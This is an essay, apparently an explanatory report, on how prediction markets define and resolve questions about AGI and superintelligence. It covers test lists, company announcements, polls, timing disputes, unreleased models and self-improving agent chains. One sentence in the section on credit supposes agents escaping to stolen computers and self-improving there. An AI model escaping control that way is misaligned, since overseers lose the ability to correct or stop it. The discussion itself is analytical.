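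Either Metaculus question can also resolve without a public test if the developers make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system meets the criteria. The statement has to concern the listed tasks, so a general claim to have built AGI wouldn't be enough, but the resolution would still depend on the developers' word.

Lists like these go out of date quickly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a test of expert questions from many disciplines, on which the best model scored 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the same test with tools. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra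 scored 98%.

Today's models still fail nearly every general definition of superintelligence, but a market that set the threshold at 90% on Tier 4 would have resolved to OpenAI in September 2026. That might have seemed a sensible mathematical threshold in the summer of 2025.

### Announcements

An announcement is easier to check than a list of tests. The Metaculus question on whether a major AI lab would claim in 2025 to have developed AGI opened on 20 December 2024, and at one point 355 forecasters gave it a 5% chance. It resolved No. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket, lists about $358,000 of trading on a similar question about OpenAI, where shares in No eventually sold for 99.9 cents.

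The 2026 version of the Polymarket question resolves Yes if "OpenAI or an official representative of the company announces" by 31 December that it has created an AGI. The main source for resolution is official information from OpenAI, but a consensus of credible reporting also counts. ClearMarket, which grades the wording of market rules, describes this as "multiple sources, no tie-break". The rule would be easy to apply to a press release headed "We have built AGI", but OpenAI's executives have been much less direct than that.

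Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, a TIME article published on 26 August 2026, is based on interviews with OpenAI's leaders. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told TIME that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of 2026, as eWeek reported the next day. He also expected Astra to be the first model to invent things in a way that matters, and called that "a very AGI-like thing". The first remark is a prediction and the second compares one ability to AGI, so Altman did not claim in either that OpenAI had built AGI.

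A harder case came a week later, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." A reporter had asked whether this was a formal declaration, and Brockman replied that AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack, as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

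Under the Polymarket rule, a trader holding Yes could argue that a company's president is an official representative and that companies make announcements at press briefings. A trader holding No could answer that Brockman gave a personal opinion and avoided making it official when a reporter asked. The No argument seems stronger, but only because of that follow-up question. Without it, his opening remarks would have been considerably harder to dismiss.

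Kalshi's market on whether any company will announce AGI has a stricter rule. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the company must explicitly state that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Statements about "AGI-like", "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" systems don't count, which rules out Altman's remark because he used almost the same wording. A remark by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is harder to judge. On an earnings call in August 2026, he said that for many tasks "we" can say we have achieved AGI, as 新智元 reported. He was speaking on a public company's official call and used one of the required verbs. But "we" could have meant the whole industry, and AGI "for many tasks" is arguably not AGI.

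Resolution criteria can also be too loose about whose statements count. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* counted statements from key executives alongside press releases and blog posts. It resolved No, but if the question had been about Astra, Brockman's briefing would have given traders plenty to argue about. Executives can also retract their remarks. TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes a Forbes profile in which Altman said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later, he told Forbes that this was "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". A market that accepted the first remark immediately would have paid out before he withdrew it.

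The larger problem is that the speaker has reasons to make or withhold the claim that have little to do with the technology. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI might as well use it to its advantage. On Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI*, a trader complained that an ambiguous clause could lead to a Yes resolution even if OpenAI only wanted to get out of a contract. Windows Central reported that Altman said of AGI in a podcast interview, "we never defined that", which would leave OpenAI free to choose when to claim it.

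Traders seem to take this into account. In June 2026, Kalshi's prices implied a 64% chance that some company would announce AGI before 2029 and a 73% chance before 2031. Three months earlier, Metaculus forecasters estimated that an AI would pass the harder list of tests in September 2032. The two platforms have different forecasters, so the gap isn't a precise measure, but it fits the idea that companies will claim AGI well before an AI passes those tests.

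An announcement would be a poor guide to which developer built superintelligence first. Birch may take months to realise what its agents have built, and if a rival with a weaker system announced superintelligence in the meantime, a market that relied on announcements would resolve to the rival.

### Polls

Polling people on whether AGI or superintelligence exists avoids relying on an outdated test or a self-interested developer. Manifold has a market on whether six months or fewer will separate the two, and monthly polls of the site's users determine both dates. In one poll, users vote on whether weak AGI exists. In the other, which was to start in September 2024, they vote on whether weak superintelligence exists. Neither term is defined, except that the system need not be able to manipulate the physical world.

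The count starts in the first month in which more users say yes than no to AGI. If seven or more months pass before the superintelligence poll also has a majority, the market resolves No. It resolves Yes if superintelligence gets its majority sooner, or even before AGI does. When the market opened, a third of respondents already thought that weak AGI existed, and a trendline pointed to a majority in February 2025.

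The market's creator presents the poll as more scientific than criteria chosen by a single person. A poll lets the term keep whatever meaning people give it, so nobody has to guess in 2024 which benchmark will matter in 2030. It also costs almost nothing to run. But that meaning can change before the question resolves, for example if users raise their standards as they get used to better models. Forecasters then have to predict the standards as well as the technology. People who hold shares in the market can also vote, and a few dozen votes might be enough to swing the result.

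Using the first majority also makes it more likely that the question resolves before most users think superintelligence has arrived. Suppose 45% of users think it has, and a new random sample of 50 users votes each month. The chance that at least 26 say yes is about one in five in any given month, and the chance that this happens at least once in twelve months is about 93%. Requiring three majorities in a row would make this much less likely.

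A poll on which company built the first superintelligence would have a more basic weakness, because voters know only what has become public. They might recognise that Birch's system was extraordinary once they had used it, but they couldn't judge whether Cedar had a better one in secret two years earlier.

### Effects on the economy

Another approach is to measure the system's consequences instead of the system itself. For example, a question could resolve based on whether a country's output grows by 30% in a year, or whether AI does half of the work that people did in 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly took this approach in their contract, which tied AGI to $100 billion in profits.

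Statistical agencies publish growth figures on a schedule, and a company can't raise them by training a model on test answers. The figures also have no ceiling at the human level. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and one that grows by 30% doubles in under three. No large economy has sustained 30% growth, so a decade of it would be strong evidence that something far more productive than people was doing the work.

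Output figures arrive late, however, and may not reflect a superintelligence at all, since a government could ban it, its owner could keep it for private research, or companies could take ten years to reorganise around it. The figures also won't show whose system came first if output grows by 30% while businesses are using systems from Alder, Birch and a dozen other developers.

Measuring the share of work that AI can do avoids the problem of slow adoption. The Forecasting Research Institute used this approach in its LEAP survey of AI experts, which describes scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle roughly half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person about eight hours in 2025. A capability counts if a system has it, whether or not anyone uses it. The system must cost no more than a 2025 professional's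 salary for the same time, and it should typically be at least as reliable as that professional.

Fixing the year matters because people move to new tasks as AI takes over old ones. The share of current human work that AI can do might therefore stay low for decades, even while AI did nearly everything that people used to do. Asking about 2025 jobs avoids this problem, but someone still has to decide which jobs to include and how to test whether AI can do them, which turns the economic measure back into a list of tests. The choice between asking about tasks and asking about occupations also matters. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers, their forecasts for automating all tasks differed from those for automating all occupations, although an occupation is arguably just a set of tasks.

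### Whether forecasters read the criteria

This careful wording is wasted if forecasters answer a question's title rather than its criteria, and some critics suspect that many do. The Metaculus question on the harder list offers some evidence. Metaculus users have listed factors that could change the forecast, including AI funding, US regulation, a war between China and Taiwan, and agents that can reliably complete more than 50 steps. None of the twelve factors shown in early December 2026 mentioned robot hands, model cars or Turing tests, even though the model car requirement may well determine when the question resolves.

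The Metaculus forecast for the same question also moved more than three years earlier, from June 2033 at the end of October 2025 to 2030 in December 2026. The most striking advances in that time were in software and mathematics, which would bring AGI closer in most people's minds without doing much to help a robot assemble the model Ferrari. Forecasters may have skipped the criteria, but better AI may also speed up robotics, and funding or a war would affect robots too. A reader who wants to know when AGI will arrive can't tell how much of the 2030 estimate is about AGI and how much is about the model car.

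Other traders read the rules closely and resent them. The one who complained about the "hint" market was confident that its creator had been interested in actual AGI, but the creator's account no longer existed, and the trader didn't know how literally whoever took over would apply the clause. The market's title did include a clear warning, "[read description]".

The LEAP survey led to a dispute about what respondents thought they were answering. In November 2025, a critic objected that even the slow scenario described very fast progress. That scenario included literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student, songs as good as a major label's, and household robots that could make coffee and unload a dishwasher. Metaculus forecasters didn't expect such robots until 2032. Someone who expected much less progress had no scenario to choose, and the label "slow" might have persuaded others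 that this was the least progress they should expect.

One of the survey's authors replied that the question asked which scenario would "best match" reality, so anyone who expected less progress could still choose the slow one. The author considered the panel capable of understanding this and added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, but agreed that the published results should have included the words "best matching". The reply is fair, but two experts who choose the slow scenario can mean very different things if one thinks it is nearly AGI and the other thinks it describes 2025.

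The second, more damaging objection was that the survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but the institute reported their answers as probabilities. It said the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress. The critic pointed out that a forecaster who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow", and one who is 99% sure, would both answer 30%. Similarly, predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

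The author first defended the probabilities, saying that the method relied on the wisdom of crowds and could reward good answers to a question with no objective result. By early December the institute had changed its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say that the rapid scenario fits best. The critic was right, and the correction matters to anyone who uses the figures, because the 23% is a forecast of what experts will say, not the probability of rapid AI progress.

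The critic also cited an earlier survey by the institute on the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they were asked for odds of one in some number and given examples such as the risk of being struck by lightning. The author replied that very small probabilities are hard to elicit, and that this is a different problem from how a question describes its scenarios. That difficulty probably explains the size of the effect, but the wording still changed the answer.

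### Testing above the human level

Tests that people write and mark are limited by what those people know. Specialists wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, so a perfect score would show that a system knows what those specialists know. That is more than any one person knows, so the exam is decent evidence of breadth, but it can't show that the system is better than each specialist in their own field. Scores near the top may also be misleading. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a system that is always right will score 97%, and one that has learned the examiners' mistakes will score higher.

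One way past the limit is to use problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work by hand, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, finding the answer can be beyond all the computers on Earth, but checking it still takes a fraction of a second. Mathematical proofs are similar when a computer can check each step. It can confirm a proof that no mathematician was able to find, even if none yet understands it. Machines and medicines can also be tested without anyone knowing how the designer thought of them, though a clinical trial takes years.

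Contests are another option. Chess ratings are based on results, so people can tell which player is stronger without understanding the moves. In the standard system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the points in their games. If one program is rated 400 points above the best human and a second program 400 above the first, the second should score about 99% against the human. Ratings can keep rising this way long after people have stopped being useful opponents. The same method could work for negotiation games, cyberattack and defence, or trading, where the result decides who was better.

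A forecasting site could also enter the system in its own tournaments and score its forecasts against what happens. Even a superintelligence might have only a small lead over other forecasters, since some events may be as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, and a resolver would need many questions to distinguish skill from luck. But the system couldn't have memorised the answers, and the people setting the questions wouldn't need to know them in advance.

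These methods all need a result that somebody can check. Much of what the definitions cover has no such result, including Bostrom's "general wisdom", good moral judgement, and plans that take thirty years to carry out. People would have to judge those answers, and a system far more persuasive than its judges could convince them without being right. A test that required checkable results in mathematics, engineering, contests and forecasting would be demanding, but a system could pass it and still be worse than a good manager at settling a dispute between two employees.

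## What makes a system the first

Even with an agreed threshold and a reliable test, a resolver comparing two developers has to know which date counts. A rule could use the date when the system first has the ability, when someone in the developer's organisation recognises this, when the developer announces it, or when outsiders verify it. These dates can be months apart, and the choice between them can change which developer was first.

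Suppose that Cedar's secret system does exist and that Cedar eventually tells the public about it.

| Event | Cedar | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| The system has the ability | March | May |
| The developer announces it | July | June |
| Outsiders verify it | September | October |

Cedar is first by ability and verification, and Birch by announcement. These dates don't show who was first by recognition, because Cedar's staff could have realised what they had at any time from March to July, and Birch's at any time from May to June. A trader who thinks Cedar is ahead but secretive should buy Cedar under an ability rule and Birch under an announcement rule, so two markets with the same title could have very different prices.

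The date of an announcement is the easiest to establish. Manifold's *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?* uses the first credible announcement from a government body, major research organisation or established technology company, even if scientists later dispute it. But the market resolves Yes if either country makes an announcement by the end of 2030, so its 60% price doesn't show which country is more likely to be first.

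Verification gives stronger evidence, but its date depends partly on how quickly the testers work and when the developer gives them access. Cedar is first by verification date only because its testers took two months and Birch's took four.

### Unreleased systems

The ability date is closest to what most people mean by "first", but it is the hardest to establish because the strongest systems are often secret. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. These models have not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. But people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies do so, a superintelligence might go unannounced for years.

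In July 2025, the blogger Simon Willison quoted Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that people at a frontier laboratory usually know what the best models can do "months before anyone else". But Brown also said that OpenAI's latest mathematics result had surprised many of the company's own researchers (Willison, 2025). Even a resolver who could interview a laboratory's whole staff might therefore get the date wrong.

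Several mathematical results from 2026 came from models that the public couldn't use. On 1 August, about a month before GPT-6 Astra's launch, Willison (2026) reported in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI had credited ten of them to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by another internal system.

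The dates of that proof are unusually clear. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided to try the problem after hearing rumours on 1 September, and that its agents found a solution on 5 September. Checking it in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof, took another 17 hours. OpenAI published the result on 8 September. But none of these is the date when the model became able to solve the problem. It probably had the ability before anyone asked it to try, since OpenAI said that a "step change" in the model's performance had helped inspire the attempt.

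Rivals may also disagree about which achievement's date counts. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year working on related problems with help from AI when they had a breakthrough on 15 August. They rushed to publish their results when OpenAI published its own. Anyone resolving a market on which company's AI reached the result first would have had to decide whether a breakthrough counted or only a complete proof, and whether a related problem was close enough to count.

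Verification can also come long after announcement. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by a model that had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) attributes them to an unreleased model and repeats OpenAI's warning that some results without a Lean version "could have issues". Those results had been announced but not yet verified.

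The announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, came with evidence for verifying it. On 20 November, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge had released millions of lines of Lean code for a proof of more than 250,000 pages. According to Mills, the model used was an unreleased research version of Claude. The proof shows that this model had the ability by 20 November, but not when it first had it. No equivalent of Lean exists for checking a claim to superintelligence.

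Cedar could make its March date easier to prove by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its system that month. This is a short code computed from the system's files, and changing the files would almost certainly change the code. Testers could then confirm in September that they had the March version, and Cedar wouldn't have to reveal anything about the system before then. The fingerprint would have to cover the scaffold as well as the weights. If Cedar didn't publish it until July, it couldn't serve as evidence for the March date.

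### The Olympiad bet

Forecasters have already argued at length about whether an ability must be demonstrated or need only exist. The argument began with a disagreement between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which high-school students have two four-and-a-half-hour sessions to solve six problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded his own probability that an AI would win gold by 2025 as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%.

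Christiano and Yudkowsky had made slightly different predictions. Christiano's was about an AI "built before the IMO", while Yudkowsky's was about "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Yudkowsky chose his wording because a proposed contest, the IMO Grand Challenge, would have required developers to release their AI publicly before the Olympiad began. He called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a prediction false even if the capability existed.

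Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quoted both men and would resolve Yes if either acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In early 2025, its traders debated whether o3, an OpenAI model, could count if it did well enough on the 2024 problems. One trader thought it should, provided OpenAI could confirm that o3 hadn't been exposed to the questions, because the capability would plainly exist. Another replied that the model had to predate the contest. A third pointed out that the training data of a model trained after the contest might have included the answers. Christiano then told traders that he would judge only by the 2025 Olympiad.

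That did not completely settle the matter, because the market's creator had ruled on Manifold that only one of the two men had to accept a success. Yudkowsky could still have accepted one from late 2025 that Christiano rejected. Manifold also closed a version of the market with cash prizes because its criteria were "not really good enough".

Christiano later wrote a much more detailed rule, which *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) called thorough. He would concede after a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had earned gold on that year's problems. The announcement could come after that date. "Built" meant that the software was written, the computers existed, and someone had chosen the settings for the attempt. A company could not run a hundred systems and report only the one that earned gold.

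Christiano would generally trust that nobody had adjusted the system after seeing the problems if the attempt took place within a week of the contest. A longer delay would make him more suspicious, because a company with a finished system would have no real reason to wait. He said his probability would have been about 10% instead of 8% if the AI could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year, and much higher if it could attempt any past Olympiad at any time.

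The date when an AI first counts as having an ability can depend on how much computing power and help the resolution criteria allow. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), argued that capability is not a single quantity. Students who might not reliably win bronze under normal conditions, he said, could reliably win gold if they had several days per question, worked together, or let their team leader submit only the best answers.

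The two leading companies were in much the same position as Cedar and Birch. OpenAI announced a gold-medal score on Saturday 19 July 2025, after three former medallists had graded its model's proofs. Google DeepMind waited until Monday, when it could announce that the Olympiad's own graders had certified its score. OpenAI was therefore the first to announce, and DeepMind was the first to have its score officially verified. Nobody outside the companies knows whose model was first able to reach that score. The Manifold market resolved Yes after Christiano confirmed the result, but a market on which company had won gold first would have needed a rule for choosing between them.

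Other markets on the Olympiad used different conditions:

- Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required that some members of the public could already use the model. It resolved No.
- Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* required reliable publications to report the result within a month of the contest.
- Polymarket's version, which Struct lists as *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, relied on the IMO Grand Challenge and a separate AI mathematics prize. In the last listed trades, Yes cost a tenth of a cent, presumably because neither source had recorded a winner.
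- A Metaculus question, which *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* quotes, used the date on which an AI performed well enough on the most recent Olympiad.

### When there is no moment of crossing

The Olympiad at least had an exact threshold for gold, 35 of 42 points in 2025, and both companies scored exactly 35. But passing a threshold doesn't mean ability has suddenly jumped. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five problems both models solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. If one more of the six problems had been that hard, the same models would probably have missed gold.

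Superintelligence has no official threshold, and if ability grows gradually, there may be no particular day when a system becomes superintelligent. The choice of threshold can change which system counts as first, as well as the date. Suppose a resolver measures the share of tasks at which each system beats the best human. At the start of March, Cedar's system is at 90% and gains one percentage point a month, while Birch's is at 80% and gains five. At those rates, Cedar's system would be first to reach 92%, but Birch's would be first to reach 95%.

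With a threshold of 90%, Cedar is first in March and Birch follows in May, as in the earlier example. At 92%, Cedar still wins, but by less than two weeks. Both systems reach 92.5% at the same time, and Birch wins at any higher threshold. Changing the mix of tasks can also change which system is first if, for instance, Cedar's is better at science and Birch's is better at running companies.

The threshold also affects questions that don't name a developer. On the Manifold market *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, Cedar's system would have two months to overtake every government before it had a rival if the threshold were 90%, and no time if it were 92.5%.

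Words like "heap" and "bald" have clear cases but no obvious boundary. Some philosophers, called epistemicists, think such words do have a sharp boundary but nobody can know where it is. On this view, either Cedar or Birch really was first, but the resolver lacks the information to say which. Metaculus' label for unclear facts, Ambiguous, would fit best. Further testing wouldn't help, because the resolver could know everything about both systems and still not know where the boundary was.

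Another response is that there is a band of borderline cases, say from 90% to 95%. Under supervaluationism, "Cedar was first" is true only if it is true for every threshold in the band. It is true for thresholds below 92.5% and false for those above, so overall it is neither true nor false. The problem is then the question's wording, so Annulled would fit better. A market could also split the payout, with Cedar and Birch each getting half if every threshold in the band is equally reasonable. Christiano planned something similar for the Olympiad. If it was unclear whether the graders would give an AI's answers full credit, he would resolve the question to his own probability that they would.

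A resolver can sometimes tell which system was first even though "superintelligence" is vague. If Birch's system gained only two points a month, it wouldn't catch Cedar's until both reached 100%. Cedar would then be first at every threshold in the band, and the resolver could pay its backers without choosing an exact threshold.

The simplest response is to set a cut-off, say 92%, before anyone knows the scores. The question then has an answer, although Birch would have won with a cut-off of 93%. Even so, the test may not be precise enough to apply the cut-off. If a system would beat the best human at 92% of all possible tasks, its score on a random sample of 500 would typically be off by about 1.2 percentage points, so a one-point difference between rivals could easily be due to chance. A larger sample would help, but halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

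### Ties and late discoveries

In Manifold's market on China and the United States, announcements on the same day are a tie, and both countries count as first. The rules don't specify a time zone. An announcement at 8 a.m. on a Tuesday in Beijing comes on Monday evening in Washington, so whether it ties with an American announcement from Monday morning depends on which time zone the resolver uses.

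If two developers tie, a market with one answer per developer could count both as winners, split the payout, or use another date to break the tie. It could also treat dates within 30 days of each other as tied, which makes sense when nobody can tell the exact day a system gained an ability. The cutoff would still be sharp, since developers 31 days apart would not tie, but people would have less reason to argue over a few hours.

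An earlier system may also come to light after the question has resolved. If the rule uses ability dates and the resolver pays Birch's backers in June, Cedar's announcement in July will suggest that the payment was a mistake. Waiting 90 days after the first credible claim would leave time for Cedar's announcement and perhaps its verification in September. But the wait wouldn't help if Cedar kept its system secret for two years. One Manifold trader expected companies to keep a breakthrough secret for longer if they thought powerful AGI was close.

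Sometimes people discover what a system can do only after it has been public for a while. After the 2025 Olympiad, researchers used new scaffolding to get much better answers from an existing model, and traders in Manifold's market *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* had to decide whether that counted. One trader, who admitted to having a stake in the outcome, argued that it shouldn't because nobody had published the scaffold before the contest. The researchers had also given the model small hints on two problems. Similarly, someone might show in 2035 that a model from 2031 would have qualified as a superintelligence with the right scaffold. The 2031 model could then become the first superintelligence retroactively if the criteria define the system as the weights alone, but if they include the scaffold, the system didn't exist until 2035.

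Reopening the question could correct the answer, but this would be easier on a site that awards points than on a real-money market, where winners may already have withdrawn and spent their payouts. If the discovery of an older model could always change the result, traders could never be sure that a payout was final. The criteria could instead set a deadline for evidence, such as one year after the first credible announcement, and ignore later evidence. The question would then be about the first superintelligence known by that deadline. If Cedar kept quiet for two years, Birch would remain the winner even after everyone knew that Cedar had been first.

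## Whether a self-modifying system counts, and as whose

Suppose Birch's agents build a successor to the system Birch trained, each successor builds the next, and the third passes the threshold. Nobody at Birch built that model, so paying those who bet on Birch assumes that it still counts as Birch's. A resolver has to decide whether it is a heavily modified version of the system Birch trained or a new system and, if it is new, who developed it.

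### Four ways a system can change

A system could keep learning while people use it, so that its weights never settle. Most chatbots don't work this way, but AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, learned from its own games during training. According to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, it played itself millions of times and within days could beat earlier versions of AlphaGo. People at DeepMind wrote the learning procedure, but the program's own games supplied the data that changed its weights. A system that learned this way in use would have no final version, and its weights could change within a day of passing a test for superintelligence.

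An agent can also rewrite its own scaffold without changing its weights. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with one coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, a program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, producing a new agent. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

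After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. People still controlled the model's weights, which were frozen, and how the program chose parents, which the agents couldn't change. Some other systems have fewer limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the improvement procedure itself, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools during a task.

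In the Birch case, an AI trains a separate successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet." OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports its agents' progress on parts of that job. In October, the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

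Success also depends on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimated success rates as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so better models may not explain the whole increase. The percentages cover only the tasks researchers chose to hand over, so they don't mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research.

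Finally, a group of agents may be able to do something that none of them could do alone. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, can direct a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked in parallel on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results. The agents shared their findings and closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, although people had chosen the problem and the scoring. A group like this can improve without any change to its weights or code. If Birch's agents passed the threshold only when 5,000 of them worked together, Birch might have created the superintelligence by renting more computers.

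### When a changed system is still the same system

Philosophers use identity criteria to decide such cases. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. One determines whether two things are the same at one time, which a resolver needs to know to count agents. The other determines whether a thing persists through change. Both are hard to apply to artefacts. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that many philosophers came to doubt that artefacts have such criteria because an artefact can have several purposes and different materials can serve the same purpose.

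In the classic puzzle of the ship of Theseus, the owners replace the planks one at a time until none of the originals is left, and people disagree about whether it is still the same ship. Thomas Hobbes added a collector who reassembles the old planks, so that two ships have a claim to be the original. A model that learns in use could raise the same problem, since after three years every weight might have changed while a backup of the original still existed.

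For Birch, suppose the agents made the first successor by training a copy of their own weights further. The first successor trained the second from scratch, and the second trained the third with a new architecture. Four tests of whether each is still the system Birch trained give different answers:

| Test | First successor | Second successor | Third successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | No | No | No |
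| Continuous causal history | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same function | Yes, it improves the product | Yes, it improves the product | Doubtful, it can do far more |
| Same operator | Yes | Yes | Yes, while Birch controls it |

The weights test is too strict for a model that learns, because one more day of training would create a new system. It is also too lenient for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which would count as the same system even after more than doubling its scores, because its weights were frozen. In the Polyglot experiment, Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the agents modified their code and OpenAI's o3-mini when the agents were evaluated, so if the weights define the system, the system that made the improvements was not the one evaluated.

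Causal history works better for gradual change but is harder to apply to branching. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined surgeons transplanting each half of a person's brain into a different body. Both patients wake up with the person's memories and character. They can't both be the original person, since they are two people, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity rather than identity, and one person can be psychologically continuous with two later people.

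AI systems often branch. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive is a family tree, and Birch's agents could have built two successors that each led to a superintelligence. Parfit's conclusion means a question writer doesn't have to decide whether the third successor "is" the original system. The criteria can instead give credit for a relation, such as descent from a model Birch trained, that several systems can satisfy at once.

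The function test is weakest in the case that matters most, because a superintelligence can by definition do a great deal that its predecessor couldn't. The operator test is the easiest to apply, because contracts and server records show who runs a system. But it identifies a system only by who controls it, so if Birch sold its servers, the model would count as a new system even if its weights hadn't changed.

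Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that a system able to modify itself deeply enough may have no fixed identity. The argument treats an update as an operation U, and an identity test as an operation Π that keeps only the features that make the system what it is. Those features survive the update if the order of the two operations makes no difference:

$$U\Pi = \Pi U$$

For example, suppose a system is described by two numbers, its goal g and its skill s, and Π keeps the goal and sets the skill to zero. An update that doubles the skill turns (g, s) into (g, 2s). Applying Π before or after this update gives (g, 0), so the system keeps its identity. An update that lets skill alter the goal might turn (g, s) into (g + s, s). Applying Π after this update gives (g + s, 0), but applying it before gives (g, 0), so the system has not kept its goal.

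Perrier is mainly concerned with a system that can also change how it tells its own parts apart, which would change what an identity test measures. The system's identity would then depend on which features an observer chose to hold fixed. This could be a serious problem for a system that has to recognise its own later versions, but a resolver is better placed because the market's rules are outside the system. Perrier notes that ordinary software already gets its identity from outside, through source control and institutional records. Birch's records could do the same for the three successors, as long as none of the successors could edit them.

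### Birch, nobody or the AI

Whichever test a resolver uses, they still have to decide who gets the credit. One view is that Birch keeps it however long the chain becomes, because Birch trained the agents, paid for the computers and could have turned them off. A factory owner who installs robots still gets credit for the cars, and would presumably keep it if the robots designed better robots. Arbel and colleagues want the law to tie every action by an AI to a human principal, which they call "thin" identity. They are writing about liability for harm, but the records this requires would also show whose agents started the chain.

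The problem is that this argument also applies to Alder, another human developer earlier in the chain, because the agents would not have existed without its base model. The argument weakens as the chain gets longer. If the agents had escaped to stolen computers and gone through a hundred generations there, Birch's claim to the resulting system would look less like a factory owner's claim to the factory's products and more like a grandparent's claim to a grandchild's invention.

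A second view avoids this by ending the developer's credit once the system has changed enough on its own. It holds that developing something means making choices about its design, and Birch's staff made none of the choices that separate the third successor from the agents. On this view, they developed a good coding agent but not the superintelligence.

But if the credit lapses, it doesn't pass to another company. A market that listed only companies would then have to annul or resolve to "none of these", and a trader who had correctly predicted that the decisive work would happen on Birch's computers would win nothing. Good expected machines to design better machines, and many people still think superintelligence will come about that way. A rule that returns everyone's stakes in that case is of little use for forecasting it.

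The third view is that the AI is the developer. Arbel and colleagues argue that AIs are already distinct actors, because they pursue their own goals and make countless decisions that no human "conceives of, reviews, or ratifies". Birch would have been the third successor's developer if Birch's staff had chosen its architecture, data and training method, so if the second successor made those choices, on this view it is the developer.

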